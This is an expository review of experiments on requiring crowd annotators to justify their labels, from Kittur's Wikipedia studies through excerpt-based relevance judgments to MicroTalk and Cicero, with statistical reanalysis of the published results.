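# Requiring annotators to write rationales for their judgments

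## What a rationale is and how annotators are asked for one

In data annotation, a rationale is a reason that a person gives for a label. Annotators give each item in a set a label from a fixed scheme, such as spam or not spam, a favourable or unfavourable film review, or a web page that is relevant or not relevant to a search request. They may be trained staff, students, or crowd workers recruited through an online marketplace such as Amazon's Mechanical Turk and paid a few cents per item. Researchers use the labels to train classifiers, test search engines and, more recently, shape the behaviour of language models. A label of "not relevant" does not show whether the annotator read the page carefully, misunderstood the request or clicked at random, and researchers ask for rationales partly to find out.

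### Gold labels, majority votes and kappa

Many experiments on rationales use relevance judgments, in which an annotator reads a search request and a web page and rates how well the page answers the request. Researchers check the rating against a gold label, a reference answer that usually comes from an expert. Gold labels for web search typically come from TREC, a series of evaluations that the US standards agency NIST has organised since 1992. Accuracy is the share of an annotator's labels that match the gold labels.

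Kutlu, McDonnell and colleagues (2020), in *Annotator Rationales for Labeling Tasks in Crowdsourcing*, had crowd workers rate 700 web pages that already had TREC labels. The workers used four grades, from "definitely not relevant" to "definitely relevant". TREC had used three, so the team merged grades before comparing the workers' ratings with TREC's labels. The merging affects the score, because a worker who answers "probably relevant" where the gold label is "highly relevant" counts as wrong on a three-grade scale but right on a two-grade one.

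Gold labels contain mistakes too. In a pilot study with a different set of TREC labels, Kutlu and colleagues found that their workers agreed with each other and with one author, but not with the gold labels. They never worked out why, and abandoned that set. For the main study, one author re-rated 200 of the 700 pages blind and matched TREC 95% of the time on two grades and 88% on three, which gives some idea of how closely a careful second reader matches the gold labels.

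Individual crowd workers often make mistakes, so requesters commonly buy several labels for each item and take a majority vote. Voting helps when annotators make different mistakes, but not when they all misread an item in the same way, and it can end in a tie. For *In the Eye of the Beholder* (2026), Riedler, Orth and colleagues had five annotators decide whether a sentence follows from a description, contradicts it or does neither. Four of the 225 items split two-two-one, and eight did when a photograph replaced the description. On items that split three to two, average confidence was still about 4.7 on a six-point scale, so the outvoted annotators were not obviously careless.

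Where no gold label exists, agreement between annotators has to stand in for accuracy. It is a weak substitute, because two people can share an error. The simplest measure is the percentage of items on which they match, but two annotators who both say "not relevant" nearly all the time will match often without reading anything. Kappa corrects for this. James (2026), in *Counting on Consensus*, gives the standard formula for two annotators:

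kappa = (Po − Pe) / (1 − Pe)

Po is the share of items that two annotators labeled the same. Pe is the share they would label the same by chance if each assigned labels at random in their usual proportions. Here is an invented example in which two annotators, Ana and Ben, rate two batches of 100 pages.

| | Batch 1 | Batch 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Both say "relevant" | 45 | 2 |
| Only Ana says "relevant" | 15 | 10 |
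| Only Ben says "relevant" | 5 | 10 |
| Neither says "relevant" | 35 | 78 |
| Observed agreement, Po | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Chance agreement, Pe | 0.50 | 0.79 |
| Kappa | 0.60 | 0.05 |

Ana and Ben agree on 80 of the 100 pages in each batch. In the first batch, Ana says "relevant" for 60 pages and Ben for 50. By chance alone, both would say it on 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.30 of the pages and neither would on 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.20, so Pe is 0.50 and kappa is (0.80 − 0.50) / (1 − 0.50) = 0.60. In the second batch, each says "relevant" for only 12 pages, so they would agree on about 79 pages by chance.

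A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, 0 means agreement no better than chance, and a negative value means that the annotators agree less often than expected by chance. Fleiss' kappa extends the measure to more than two annotators, and weighted kappa gives partial credit for near misses on an ordered scale. Researchers can also treat the gold label as one of the two annotators, which gives a chance-corrected measure similar to accuracy. Papers often call a value between 0.61 and 0.80 "substantial", following a scale that Landis and Koch proposed in 1977, though James notes that such thresholds are not universally accepted.

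The second batch shows kappa's best-known weakness, which also appears in real data. On one yes-or-no question in *Rubric-Calibrated Preferences* (2026), annotators answered yes 11.8% of the time. Kappa was 0.411, while Gwet's AC1, a coefficient that depends less on how common each answer is, was 0.846 on the same answers. A low kappa on lopsided labels may therefore be a poor guide to how well the annotators did.

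### Excerpt, free text or a list

Requesters who ask for a reason have to decide what kind to accept. A search request used by Kutlu and colleagues illustrates the options. A searcher they call Alice types "dogs for adoption". She wants information on rescue organisations, shelters, fees and what to expect, but not on breeders. The first worker rated a page from an animal sanctuary called Rooterville "probably not relevant". The table shows that label with a reason in each form.

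| Form | What the annotator supplies | For the Rooterville page |
|---|---|---|
| Label alone | A grade | "Probably not relevant" |
| Excerpt rationale | A passage copied from the item, or words highlighted in it | "Rooterville Sanctuary. For adoption: pets, pig, pigs, piggy, piggies, pork." |
| Free-text justification | A reason in the annotator's own words | Alice will probably not find her animal here, "since they seem to focus on pigs, although they mention dogs" |
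| Choice from a list | One of several reasons that the requester wrote beforehand | "The page has no relevant information" |

The excerpt and the free text are real. A second worker wrote the free text after seeing the first worker's grade and excerpt. The list entry is an illustration that nobody picked for this page. It comes from a set of reasons that another team, Hasanain and colleagues, offered to assessors of Arabic web pages. Only the free text mentions the awkward detail that the sanctuary has something to do with dogs.

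Excerpts have the advantage that a program can check whether the passage occurs on the page and how much two workers' excerpts overlap. *ERASER* (DeYoung, Jain and colleagues, 2019), a collection of seven datasets with human-marked evidence, reports average kappas between 0.62 and 0.85 for the excerpts in the six datasets where agreement was measured.

What annotators mark also depends heavily on the instructions. When Kutlu and colleagues gave no guidance on length, workers pasted fragments too short to be useful, so the team asked for two or three sentences. Annotators for e-SNLI, a large dataset of sentence pairs, had to highlight words in both sentences when the two contradicted each other, but could highlight words only in the second sentence when neither followed from the other.

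The main limitation of an excerpt is that it cannot show that something is missing. Quoting a paragraph about dog adoption proves that a page covers the topic, but quoting a paragraph about something else doesn't prove that the rest of the page leaves it out. In the study by Kutlu and colleagues, workers who had to defend a "not relevant" rating pasted an advertisement for Flash Player, an error message from a broken site, placeholder Latin and, in some cases, "N/A". *Teach Me to Explain* (Wiegreffe and Marasović, 2021), a review of 65 datasets of written explanations, found the same problem with online comments that annotators had labelled as free of personal attacks.

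Free-text rationales can include knowledge that no highlighted word contains. One example in Wiegreffe and Marasović pairs a description of a race dog running on a track with the claim that the dog is running around his yard. A crowd worker explaining why the two contradict each other wrote that a race track is not usually in someone's yard. But free text is hard to check by machine, and annotators can write remarks that are not reasons. Some requesters compromise by allowing only certain phrases or by asking for a chain of short facts. Others collect both highlights and free text. In LiveNLI, one of the datasets that *Agree, Disagree, Explain* (2025) draws on, at least ten crowd workers per item chose a label, highlighted words and wrote an explanation.

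### Timing, obligation and checking

The requester also decides who writes the rationale and when. Annotators can write it before, with, or after the label. Sometimes a different person writes it, as in e-SNLI, where workers explained labels that already existed. Wiegreffe and Marasović warn that an explainer who is unsure of the label then supplies "at best a hypothesis and at worst a guess". They prefer to have one person do both jobs or, failing that, to ask the explainers whether they agree with the label.

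A post-hoc rationale is one written after the label was settled. Riedler and colleagues collected the label and the reason together from the same annotator, so nobody had to explain another person's label. Even then, an annotator can choose a label at a glance and think of the reason afterwards.

When reasons are optional, requesters get them for fewer judgments, but making them compulsory can lower their quality. Omar Alonso, in early guidelines for crowdsourced relevance judgments that Kutlu and colleagues cite, found that compulsory comments led many workers to type unhelpful text, and he went back to optional ones. Requiring a reason for only some labels can bias workers' choices. Kutlu and colleagues considered waiving the excerpt for "not relevant" ratings, where it is the weakest evidence, but decided against it because workers might then choose that label more often to save effort.

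After collection, the requester can check the reasons or discard them unread. *Fine-Grained Perspectives* (2026) describes VariErr NLI, a dataset of about 500 sentence pairs for which every reason was checked. Four annotators wrote one sentence for every label they gave, which produced 1,933 pairs of label and reason. In a second round, each annotator judged whether each sentence, including their own, supported its label. By contrast, one condition in the study by Kutlu and colleagues ignored the submitted excerpts, to isolate how providing them affects the label. Workers usually cannot know whether their text will be checked, so if expecting a check makes them more careful, the requester may gain something even from text that nobody reads.

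### The Wikipedia experiments

The thinking behind the requirement owes much to Kittur, Chi and Suh's *Crowdsourcing User Studies With Mechanical Turk* (2008). They tested whether crowd workers could replace experts at rating the quality of Wikipedia articles, a task without a single right answer. They chose 14 articles that Wikipedia administrators had already rated and offered workers 5 cents per article. Workers scored each article on seven-point scales for qualities such as accuracy, neutrality and structure, and had to write in a text box what the article needed. Kittur, Chi and Suh included the box mainly to check whether workers had read the article.

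It showed that many had not. Fifty-eight workers gave 210 ratings in two days, and 102 of their comments (48.6%) had no content, were not constructive or were pasted from one article to the next. Sixty-four ratings took less than a minute. In all, 123 ratings were suspect on at least one of these grounds, though eight workers accounted for 73% of them. The workers' ratings correlated with the administrators' at 0.50, just short of statistical significance (p = .07).

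In the second experiment, Kittur and colleagues asked workers four questions with checkable answers before asking for a rating. Workers had to count the article's references, images and sections, and give four to six keywords that summarised it. They then rated its overall quality and explained the rating in a text box.

| | First design | With checkable questions |
|---|---|---|
| Workers and ratings | 58 and 210 | 124 and 277 |
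| Invalid comments | 48.6% | 2.5% |
| Finished in under a minute | 30.5% | 6.5% |
| Median time | 1 min 30 s | 4 min 6 s |
| Correlation with administrators | 0.50 | 0.66 |

The drop in junk is large, even allowing for the different kinds of text inspected in the two designs. The evidence for better ratings is much weaker. With 14 articles, the gap between correlations of 0.50 and 0.66 could easily be due to chance, and the authors did not test it. They also ran the two designs one after the other with different workers, and the second design replaced several scales with a single overall rating. The first design already had a compulsory free-text box, yet nearly half the workers' comments were worthless, so requiring workers to write something did not by itself produce honest work.

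Kittur and colleagues concluded from this contrast that a convincing fake answer should take at least as much effort as an honest one, a rule later designers kept returning to. Kutlu and colleagues adopted the rule but objected to the extra questions, since a worker can count images correctly and still rate at random. They argued that asking for an excerpt that supports the label ties the check to the judgment itself. Their objection is weaker for the keywords, which require some reading.

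Meanwhile, Omar Zaidan and colleagues had begun asking annotators to highlight evidence in film reviews for a different purpose, to help train classifiers. The crowdsourcing researchers adopted this form of rationale, and in 2016 McDonnell and colleagues compared relevance judgments with and without a quoted excerpt.

Asking annotators for a reason can change the labels they give, and it also produces a text that people may use for other purposes. Does the requirement make labels more accurate, even if no one reads the rationales? How much longer do annotators take, and would the money be better spent on more labels? Does a rationale describe what led the annotator to the judgment, or did the annotator make it up afterward?

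## Relevance judgments with and without a quoted excerpt

In *Why Is That Relevant?* (2016), McDonnell, Lease and colleagues tested whether crowd workers rate web pages more accurately when they must also paste in a passage that supports the rating. The same four researchers analysed the same data at greater length in a 2020 article (Kutlu and colleagues).

The team posted two versions of one task on Mechanical Turk. In the plain version, a worker read a search request with a short description of what the searcher wanted, looked at a web page and chose one of four grades. In the excerpt version, the worker did the same and also copied two or three sentences from the page to support the grade. The team asked for sentences because they feared that workers looking for keywords would call any page relevant if it contained the searcher's words.

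The 700 pages covered 43 of the 50 search topics in TREC's 2009 Web Track. According to TREC's labels, 46% of the pages were not relevant, 24% were relevant and 30% were highly relevant. The team bought five judgments per page for each version, or 3,500 per version, at 5 cents each. Anyone could take the job, regardless of approval rating or country, and the team planted no test questions with known answers, so the plain version had little protection against careless work.

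The researchers ignored the excerpts and compared only the grades.

| Measure | Plain version | Excerpt version |
|---|---|---|
| One worker, two grades | 65% | 80% |
| One worker, three grades | 47% | 64% |
| Majority vote of five, two grades | 84% | 92% |
| Majority vote of five, three grades | 74% | 84% |
| Fleiss' kappa, two grades | 0.61 | 0.79 |
| Fleiss' kappa, three grades | 0.36 | 0.59 |

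The excerpt version did better on every measure. For the vote of five on two grades, the gain of 8 points amounts to a net 56 pages out of 700. Most of the gain remained after the team merged "relevant" and "highly relevant", so it did not come only from workers telling those two grades apart better. A vote of three workers who gave excerpts came close to 90%, which the plain version did not reach with five.

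The team also tried Dawid and Skene's 1979 method, which estimates each worker's reliability from how well their labels fit everyone else's and gives reliable workers more weight. It raised the plain version from 84% to 86% on two grades but did not improve the excerpt version. Kutlu and colleagues take this as a sign that the excerpt version had already kept out some of the poor responses. That may be right, but the 2-point gain amounts to only 14 pages.

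### Who chose which version

McDonnell and colleagues call the comparison A/B testing, which usually means that an experimenter randomly assigned people to versions. Neither article describes random assignment. Workers on Mechanical Turk choose their own tasks, and about 415 people on average worked on each version. Someone who planned to click through pages as fast as possible could have opened the excerpt version, seen the extra box and left for an easier task. The people who stayed would then be more careful on average, and their labels would be better even if pasting an excerpt changed nobody's judgment.

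Equal pay makes this more plausible. The 2016 article presents the flat 5 cents as a way to hold payment constant, and the team chose it because practised workers in a pilot had finished both versions in about the same time. In the 2020 article, Kutlu and colleagues concede that some workers may have expected the excerpt version to be slower and so avoided it, abandoned it or rushed it. Rushing would have hurt the excerpt version, though avoidance and abandonment could have helped it if the workers who left were hasty. The article leaves the matter to future work and does not report how many workers started each version and gave up.

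The pilot offers some evidence that the results didn't come from low pay for extra work driving hasty workers away. The team collected eight judgments per page for each version on 70 pages, and paid 10 cents for the excerpt version and 5 for the plain one. Doubling the pay should have kept more of the hasty workers, and the team still saw essentially the same trends. But higher pay can also attract better workers, and the team published no accuracy figures from the pilot. They also came to distrust the TREC labels used in it.

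Kutlu and colleagues also checked whether the excerpt version had simply attracted more experienced workers. The check covers only about 43% of the judgments because they had lost the rest of the data by then.

| Workers | Share of judgments, plain | Accuracy, plain | Share of judgments, excerpt | Accuracy, excerpt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fewer than 20 tasks | 25% | 61.5% | 25% | 74.7% |
| 20 tasks or more | 75% | 63.0% | 78% | 78.5% |

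Both groups were more accurate with excerpts, by about 13 and 15 points. Experience does not explain the gain, since the proportions of experienced workers were similar and experience made little difference to accuracy. But "experienced" here means only that someone completed at least 20 tasks in this study, which a careless worker can also do. The check therefore cannot rule out that the excerpt version kept the more conscientious people in both groups.

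In the surviving data, the two shares for the excerpt version add up to 103%. Experienced workers made about half of all judgments in the full data but three quarters in this subset, so the surviving judgments are probably not a representative sample.

It may not matter to a requester who wants better labels from an open marketplace whether the excerpt made workers think or drove away unsuitable ones. It matters a great deal to a requester with a trained in-house team, which may have no unsuitable workers to drive away. A cleaner experiment would wait until workers accept the job, randomly assign them to the version with or without the excerpt, and count everyone who quit.

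Neither article reports a significance test or a confidence interval, but chance is an unlikely explanation for the gap between 65% and 80% for single workers. The 3,500 judgments in each version are not independent, because about 8% of the workers, or some 33 people per version, made roughly half of them. But even if each version's judgments carried no more information than 100 independent ones, the standard error of the difference would be about 6 points, and the 15-point gap is more than twice that.

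### Numbers that do not fit together

The published figures are hard to reconcile, which is a more serious problem than the missing tests. In the plain version, the workers agreed with each other fairly well (a kappa of 0.61) but were right only 65% of the time, so they must have made many of the same mistakes. Voting cannot correct shared mistakes, yet the vote of five raised accuracy by 19 points.

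A given kappa sets a calculable upper limit on the gain. With two grades, chance agreement cannot be lower than 50%. If it is exactly 50%, a kappa of 0.61 means that two workers who rated the same page agreed 0.50 + 0.61 × 0.50 = 80.5% of the time and disagreed 19.5% of the time.

Five workers make ten pairs. How many of the pairs disagree depends on how the vote splits.

| Split of the five votes | Pairs that disagree | Average accuracy of the five if the majority is right | Gain from voting |
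|---|---|---|---|
| 5 to 0 | 0 of 10 | 100% | 0 points |
| 4 to 1 | 4 of 10 | 80% | 20 points |
| 3 to 2 | 6 of 10 | 60% | 40 points |

If the majority is wrong, voting loses the same number of points, so the best case is that the majority is right on every split page.

If every split were 4 to 1, 48.75% of the pages (0.195 / 0.4) would have to be split to produce 19.5% disagreement. Voting would gain 20 points on each of those pages, or 9.75 points overall. If every split were 3 to 2, 32.5% of the pages would be split, and voting would gain 40 points on each, or 13 points overall. The gain from a real mixture of splits falls between these two totals.

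| | Plain version | Excerpt version |
|---|---|---|
| Fleiss' kappa, two grades | 0.61 | 0.79 |
| Pairs of workers who disagree | 19.5% | 10.5% |
| Largest possible gain from a vote of five | 9.75 to 13 points | 5.25 to 7 points |
| Reported gain | 19 points | 12 points |

Both versions exceed their limits. The assumption about chance agreement cannot explain this, because any higher value would mean less disagreement and a lower limit. But the calculation also assumes that the kappa, the single-worker accuracy and the vote all come from the same judgments, and that the team took the vote on two grades.

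The second of these assumptions is not quite true, because Kutlu and colleagues took the vote on the original four grades and merged them afterwards. Two workers might choose "definitely relevant" while the other three split two to one between the "not relevant" grades. The vote would then be tied at two each, and the tie-break could favor the side with fewer workers. If this happened on every split page and the tie-break always picked the right answer, the limits would rise to 19.5 and 10.5 points. Even this very unlikely outcome would only just explain the plain version's 19 points, and it would not explain the excerpt version's 12.

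The comparison with the gold labels has a similar problem. Because 54% of the pages were relevant, chance agreement between the workers' vote and TREC's labels is between 46% and 54%. A vote that is right 84% of the time must therefore have a Cohen's kappa of at least 0.65 against TREC, but the reported value for the plain version is 0.51. The 2020 article also gives the plain version's accuracy with five workers as 84%, 86% and 82% in different places. The 86% comes from the Dawid and Skene method, but the article doesn't explain the 82%.

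So at least one set of figures must be wrong, or the team calculated it on a different basis, and the articles don't give enough detail to tell which. If the single-worker accuracies and the kappas are right, a simple vote of five workers could have reached at most 78% accuracy without excerpts and 87% with them. If the vote accuracies and the kappas are right, single workers must have been at least 71% accurate without excerpts and 85% with them. If only the kappas are wrong, both accuracy comparisons stand.

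The direction of the effect is more certain than its size. The excerpt version did better for single workers, for votes and in both experience groups, so an error would have to affect the two versions quite differently to reverse the result. But neither the 15-point gain nor the 8-point gain is reliable enough to plan a budget around.

### The first word of the deciding sentence

Kutlu and colleagues consider *On aggregating labels from multiple crowd workers to infer relevance of documents* (Hosseini, Cox and colleagues, 2012) the closest earlier work to their own. The paper mainly studies how to combine labels from unreliable workers. It uses labels from the INEX 2010 Book Track, an evaluation of systems that search digitised books. For some of those labels, workers had to give a very small rationale by typing the first word of the sentence that confirmed or refuted the page's relevance.

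This is a clever way to make people read, since an honest worker only has to type a few more characters, while a careless one has to find a plausible sentence. But according to Kutlu and colleagues, Hosseini and colleagues do not explain whether anyone checked the word or how. Checking it would have been awkward, because several sentences on a page can begin with the same word, and a match would not show that the worker had picked a sensible sentence.

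With three workers per page, the task that included the typed word reached 82% accuracy and a simpler one reached 75%. The 7-point difference can't be attributed to the typed word alone, because the first task also had two test questions instead of one. It also named the search topic in its title and description to encourage self-selection by workers who knew or cared about the subject.

*Crowdsourcing for Book Search Evaluation* (Kazai, Kamps and colleagues, 2011), which involved two of the same researchers and the same book collection, compared two task designs with different quality controls and tested how the resulting labels affected the ranking of competing search systems. On measures that count only a system's first ten results, the ranking changed dramatically with the set of labels, especially when the labels came from the design with weaker controls. Rankings were steadier on measures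 that take in more of the result list. More accurate labels can therefore change which search engine appears to be best, though how much they matter depends on the measure.

### Highlighting in newspaper articles

In *Studying Topical Relevance with Evidence-based Crowdsourcing*, Inel, Haralabopoulos and colleagues (2018) ran four comparisons of relevance ratings given with and without a reason. They used 120 pairs, each consisting of a search topic and a *New York Times* article of less than about 1,000 words. Fifteen workers rated each pair in every version of the task. In half of the versions, they also gave a reason by highlighting the phrases that motivated their choice.

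Inel and colleagues recruited workers more strictly than McDonnell and colleagues did, accepting only those from four English-speaking countries whom the crowdsourcing platform had classed as experienced and accurate. Three of the authors produced the reference labels themselves instead of relying on NIST's assessors. They rated the articles independently, then discussed the cases where they strongly disagreed.

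The crowd's F1 score combines two shares: how many of the articles it called relevant really were, and how many of the relevant articles it found. A score of 1 means no mistakes. The "not relevant" label has a separate F1 score. The number of wrongly labelled articles in the table is an estimate based on the two scores.

| Task | F1 for "relevant", without and with highlighting | F1 for "not relevant", without and with | Approximate wrong labels, without and with |
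|---|---|---|---|
| Whole article, three grades merged into two | 0.85, 0.91 | 0.81, 0.90 | 20, 11 |
| Whole article, two grades | 0.90, 0.85 | 0.88, 0.84 | 13, 19 |
| Paragraphs in their original order | 0.92, 0.93 | 0.91, 0.90 | 10, 10 |
| Paragraphs in random order | 0.90, 0.95 | 0.87, 0.94 | 13, 6 |

Highlighting helped in two comparisons, made no real difference in one and hurt in one. Across all four, the crowd got about 46 labels wrong with highlighting and 56 without. Inel and colleagues conclude that highlighting makes workers more accurate. They play down the comparison where it hurt, arguing that the version without highlighting did well only at one cut-off, while the version with it performed consistently across many.

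The choice of cut-offs weakens the whole comparison. To turn fifteen opinions into one label, the researchers gave each article a score between 0 and 1 and chose the cut-off that best matched their own ratings. They chose it separately for each version, using the same articles on which they then measured accuracy, which inflates every version's accuracy by an unknown amount. Their significance tests compared the crowd with NIST's assessors, but did not compare the versions with and without highlighting. A difference of six or seven articles out of 120 could easily come from the choice of cut-off or from chance.

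The effect here is much smaller than a rise from 65% to 80%, but differences between the two experiments should shrink it. Combining fifteen votes removes most individual mistakes, and the platform had already removed many unreliable workers. If the excerpt requirement works mainly by deterring or driving away careless people, it should help less when workers have already been screened. The results are compatible with that explanation but too noisy to confirm it.

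Inel and colleagues then used the best-scoring design, with paragraphs in random order and highlighting, on 23,554 pairs of topic and article. Where NIST labels existed, the crowd matched them on 63% of articles using two grades. NIST had marked about 60% of those articles as not relevant, so a worker who rejected everything would have done nearly as well. Some of the disagreement seems to come from NIST's errors. For a topic on new hydroelectric projects, the assessors had rejected articles that described such projects at length. But on a topic about opposition to the euro, the crowd accepted articles that merely discussed the currency. The study didn't test a version without highlighting at this scale, so the result doesn't show whether highlighting helped. It suggests that the 0.95 in the small experiment was too high.

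### Pages with nothing to quote

An excerpt can prove that a page is relevant but not that it is irrelevant. This limitation applied to the 46% of pages in the experiment by McDonnell and colleagues that were not relevant.

Most workers coped by pasting something that summed up the page, like the advertisement for Flash Player. Other excerpts were harder to interpret. The team had to inspect the page behind the error message by hand to confirm that its code was broken. The team interpreted "N/A" entries to mean that those workers thought it made no sense to ask for an excerpt.

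When the text of a page did not support the judgment, workers could type a fixed sentence instead of quoting an excerpt: "The text did not help me with my decision." The team meant it for pages where pictures mattered more than words, such as a map for someone who wanted maps. Workers used it in about 10% of cases, and some also used it for irrelevant pages, which the team admits is understandable. One worker suggested a better solution for visual pages, which was to let people give the address of a link.

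The same limitation makes excerpts a weaker deterrent to cheating. Faking a "relevant" label takes about as much effort as judging honestly, because a random paragraph is likely to look wrong. But almost any paragraph is plausible for a "not relevant" label, so a worker can choose that grade without reading the document, copy the opening lines and submit something that resembles honest work.

The published tables give only overall accuracy, but a breakdown by type of page would help to explain the gain. If requiring excerpts works because annotators have to search for evidence, most of the improvement should come from pages that contain evidence. If it works because careless annotators avoid the task, accuracy should improve on pages with and without evidence.

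In the experiment by Inel and colleagues, workers gave paragraphs much lower relevance scores when they had to highlight their reasons, whether or not the article was relevant. They may have become more careful about what counts as relevant. They may also have accepted fewer paragraphs to avoid the extra highlighting, as Kutlu and colleagues had feared.

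## Free-text justifications, written alone or shown to other workers

A free-text justification, unlike an excerpt, lets a worker apply a rule from the instructions or explain how two facts fit together. Writing one can affect the worker, and reading it can change other workers' minds. The best-known experiment measured both effects, but summaries of it have tended to mix them up.

### The three steps of MicroTalk

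In *MicroTalk*, Drapeau, Chilton and colleagues (2016) asked workers on Mechanical Turk whether a sentence shows that a person has lived in a place. The guidelines contain rules that few people would guess. Being born or working in a city does not count as living there, but having held national office counts as having lived in that country. Workers also had to ignore anything they knew from outside the sentence. For example, the correct answer for a sentence about US diplomacy that mentioned "Bush and his secretary of state, Condoleezza Rice" is that Bush lived in the United States, because a man with a secretary of state must hold national office.

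The team's system, MicroTalk, splits the work into three small tasks that pay 5 cents each. In Assess, a worker answers true or false. In Justify, the worker explains the answer in a text box, at any length. In Reconsider, the worker reads someone else's reason for the opposite answer, then keeps or changes their own answer.

The system assigns Justify and Reconsider only when they are useful. Suppose five workers see the same sentence in turn, and their first answers are true, true, false, false and true.

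| Worker | First answer | Tasks | Why |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | True | Assess, Justify | Nobody has written a reason for "true" yet |
| 2 | True | Assess | A reason for "true" exists, and there is no argument against it |
| 3 | False | Assess, Justify, Reconsider | Nobody has written a reason for "false" yet, and worker 1 has argued for "true" |
| 4 | False | Assess, Reconsider | Worker 1 has argued for "true" |
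| 5 | True | Assess, Reconsider | Worker 3 has argued for "false" |

These ten tasks cost 50 cents, compared with 25 cents for five plain answers. The example assumes that worker 3 keeps the answer "false". If worker 3 changes it, MicroTalk discards the reason for "false", because its writer no longer believes it.

### What writing did for the writer

To measure the effect on individual workers, the team gave ten sentences to two groups. One group of 51 workers did only Assess, while the other 116 workers did all three tasks for every sentence. Everyone had completed at least 1,000 earlier tasks with a 97% acceptance rate and had passed a short test on the guidelines.

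| Group | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Assess only | 59% |
| All three tasks, first answers | 66% |
| All three tasks, answers after Reconsider | 71% |

The 7-point difference between 59% and 66% is the estimate of how writing a justification affects the writer's own answers, because workers gave those first answers before they saw the opposing argument for that sentence. The difference is statistically significant (p = 0.022). Drapeau and colleagues think some of the improvement came from the act of justifying itself, but say further experiments would be needed to separate the effects of Justify and Reconsider.

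Their caution is reasonable. Workers gave the first answer before they wrote their own reason too, so writing about a sentence could not have improved that answer. Any benefit must have come from expecting to write or from practice on earlier sentences. If workers finished all three tasks on one sentence before moving to the next, as the description suggests, they had also read other people's arguments about the earlier sentences, and some of those arguments explained the rules. The 66% may therefore partly reflect what workers learned from reading them.

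The groups also had different incentives. Workers in the larger group could earn a 5-cent bonus for a high-quality argument and another for a correct answer at the Reconsider step. The Assess-only group did neither task. Similar shares of each group dropped out, but the team could not rule out that different kinds of people stayed in each.

The choice of sentences is a bigger problem. The researchers took the 25 sentences that earlier workers had done worst on and kept only the 20 in which the person had lived in the place. The correct answer was therefore always "true", and a worker who clicked "true" without reading would have scored 100%. If writing reasons made workers more willing to infer that somebody lived somewhere, their accuracy would rise on these sentences and fall on a set where the correct answer was "false". The experiment can't distinguish this willingness from better judgment.

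In another of the team's experiments, workers assessed five sentences and then reconsidered them without writing any justification in between. Those who read other workers' arguments ended at 71%, the same as the group that had written a reason for each answer. The two experiments did not use the same ten sentences, so the match may be a coincidence, but it gives no sign that writing improved the final answers.

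### What reading did for the reader

The paper's best-known result, a rise in individual accuracy from 58% to 78%, compares two different groups of people. Ordinary workers who only gave answers were 58% accurate, and a selected group whom Drapeau and colleagues call "discerning workers" reached a final accuracy of 78%.

The team selected these workers with a readability formula that gives a higher school grade to text with longer words and sentences. A worker qualified if at least four of the five reasons they wrote during training scored above the median. Reading opposing arguments raised these workers' accuracy by 15 points, from 63% to 78%, compared with 5 points for the whole group, from 66% to 71%. The researchers applied the filter after collecting the data, which makes it easier to find a cut-off that looks good.

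Most of the arguments that the discerning workers read came from people outside the group, though the summary also gives the impression that the discerning workers wrote the persuasive ones. Their advantage was in responding to arguments, since the filter made almost no difference to the accuracy of first answers. Sentence complexity therefore did not show who labelled well alone.

In an early prototype, almost as many workers abandoned a correct answer because of a bad argument as corrected a wrong one because of a good argument. Showing workers both sides while they made their first assessment did not help them choose correctly.

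Better-written arguments are more persuasive, but they don't necessarily make readers more accurate. The researchers wrote expert arguments for five sentences and randomly showed workers either one of these or one by another worker. Workers changed their answers 46% of the time after reading an expert argument and 20% of the time after reading another worker's, but the changes were no more likely to be toward the correct answer. Final accuracy was 80% with expert arguments and 71% without, a difference that could be due to chance (p = 0.08).

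The Bush sentence shows that a reason can be much better or worse than the label it supports. One of the most accurate workers reasoned carefully that Bush might be the leader of another country negotiating with the United States, and got the answer wrong. One of the least accurate workers got it right but wrote "He was president", ignoring the instruction to use only the sentence.

### MicroTalk against more labels

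Paying workers to write reasons leaves less money for collecting more labels. Kutlu and colleagues write that Drapeau's team found that, on a fixed budget, buying extra labels without reasons gave more accurate results. The MicroTalk paper reports the opposite.

The team ran the full workflow with 37 workers and a plain version with 68 workers on all 20 sentences. They then simulated hiring at each budget by drawing workers in random order until the money for a sentence ran out, and repeated this 1,000 times.

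| Method | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Plain answers, majority vote | 58% |
| Plain answers, weighted by each worker's estimated reliability | 64% |
| MicroTalk with discerning workers, 40 cents per sentence | 77% |
| MicroTalk with discerning workers, highest reported accuracy | 84% |

Answers without justifications stopped improving after three or four workers. On some sentences most workers gave the wrong answer, so adding more workers did not correct the error.

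The misreading may come from another result in the same simulation. Without the filter for discerning workers, MicroTalk only matched the plain version at a budget of 30 cents per sentence, so the full workflow's advantage depends heavily on the filter.

The simulation also favours MicroTalk. The budget covers the three small tasks but not the cost of training workers, including those the filter then rejects. The team had picked unusually hard sentences, and the majority was wrong on about eight of the 20, so extra votes could not help there. On easy sentences, the extra votes would cost little and the arguments would add nothing. With 20 sentences, the difference between 84% and 64% is about four sentences. Repeating the simulation 1,000 times shows how much the order of workers matters, but it adds no new sentences or people.

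None of this tests whether justifications alone are worth buying, because the simulation had no version in which workers wrote reasons that nobody read.

Revolt, a system that Chang, Amershi and Kamar presented in 2017, comes closer to that test. According to Kutlu and colleagues, workers first label images, then explain their labels for the images they disagree on, and finally review each other's explanations. When the team collected explanations without the review, accuracy did not rise.

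This result is unsurprising because workers explain a label they have already given, so the explanation can improve the label only if writing it changes their minds. It is weaker evidence about workers who know from the start that they must defend every label. It also comes from the passage that reverses the MicroTalk finding, so it deserves less weight than a result taken directly from the experiment.

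### Live discussion in Cicero

A worker in MicroTalk reads one stored argument and can't reply to it. *Cicero* (Chen, Bragg and colleagues, 2018), whose team includes three of MicroTalk's four authors, lets workers argue with each other directly. It pairs two workers who gave opposite answers and opens a chat window that already contains both workers' written reasons. Either worker can end the chat, whether or not they agree.

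The researchers also trained workers to argue. After answering a practice question, workers picked the best justification from a list and read an explanation of what was wrong with the others. The team had tried MicroTalk's readability filter in pilots, but it had little effect and shrank the pool of workers considerably. The weak effect matters for the 84% result because the same group of researchers had used the filter before.

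They compared live discussion with their own copy of MicroTalk on 23 sentences, including the 20 from the earlier study.

| | MicroTalk copy | Live discussion |
|---|---|---|
| Workers | 12 | 9, 16 and 13 in three batches |
| Sentences per worker | 23 | 7 or 8 |
| Average gain in accuracy | 6.8 points | 16.7 points |
| Reconsider tasks or discussions per worker | 16.8 | 7.7 |
| Average time for each | 14 seconds | 225 seconds |
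| Pay for each | $0.05 | $0.50 |

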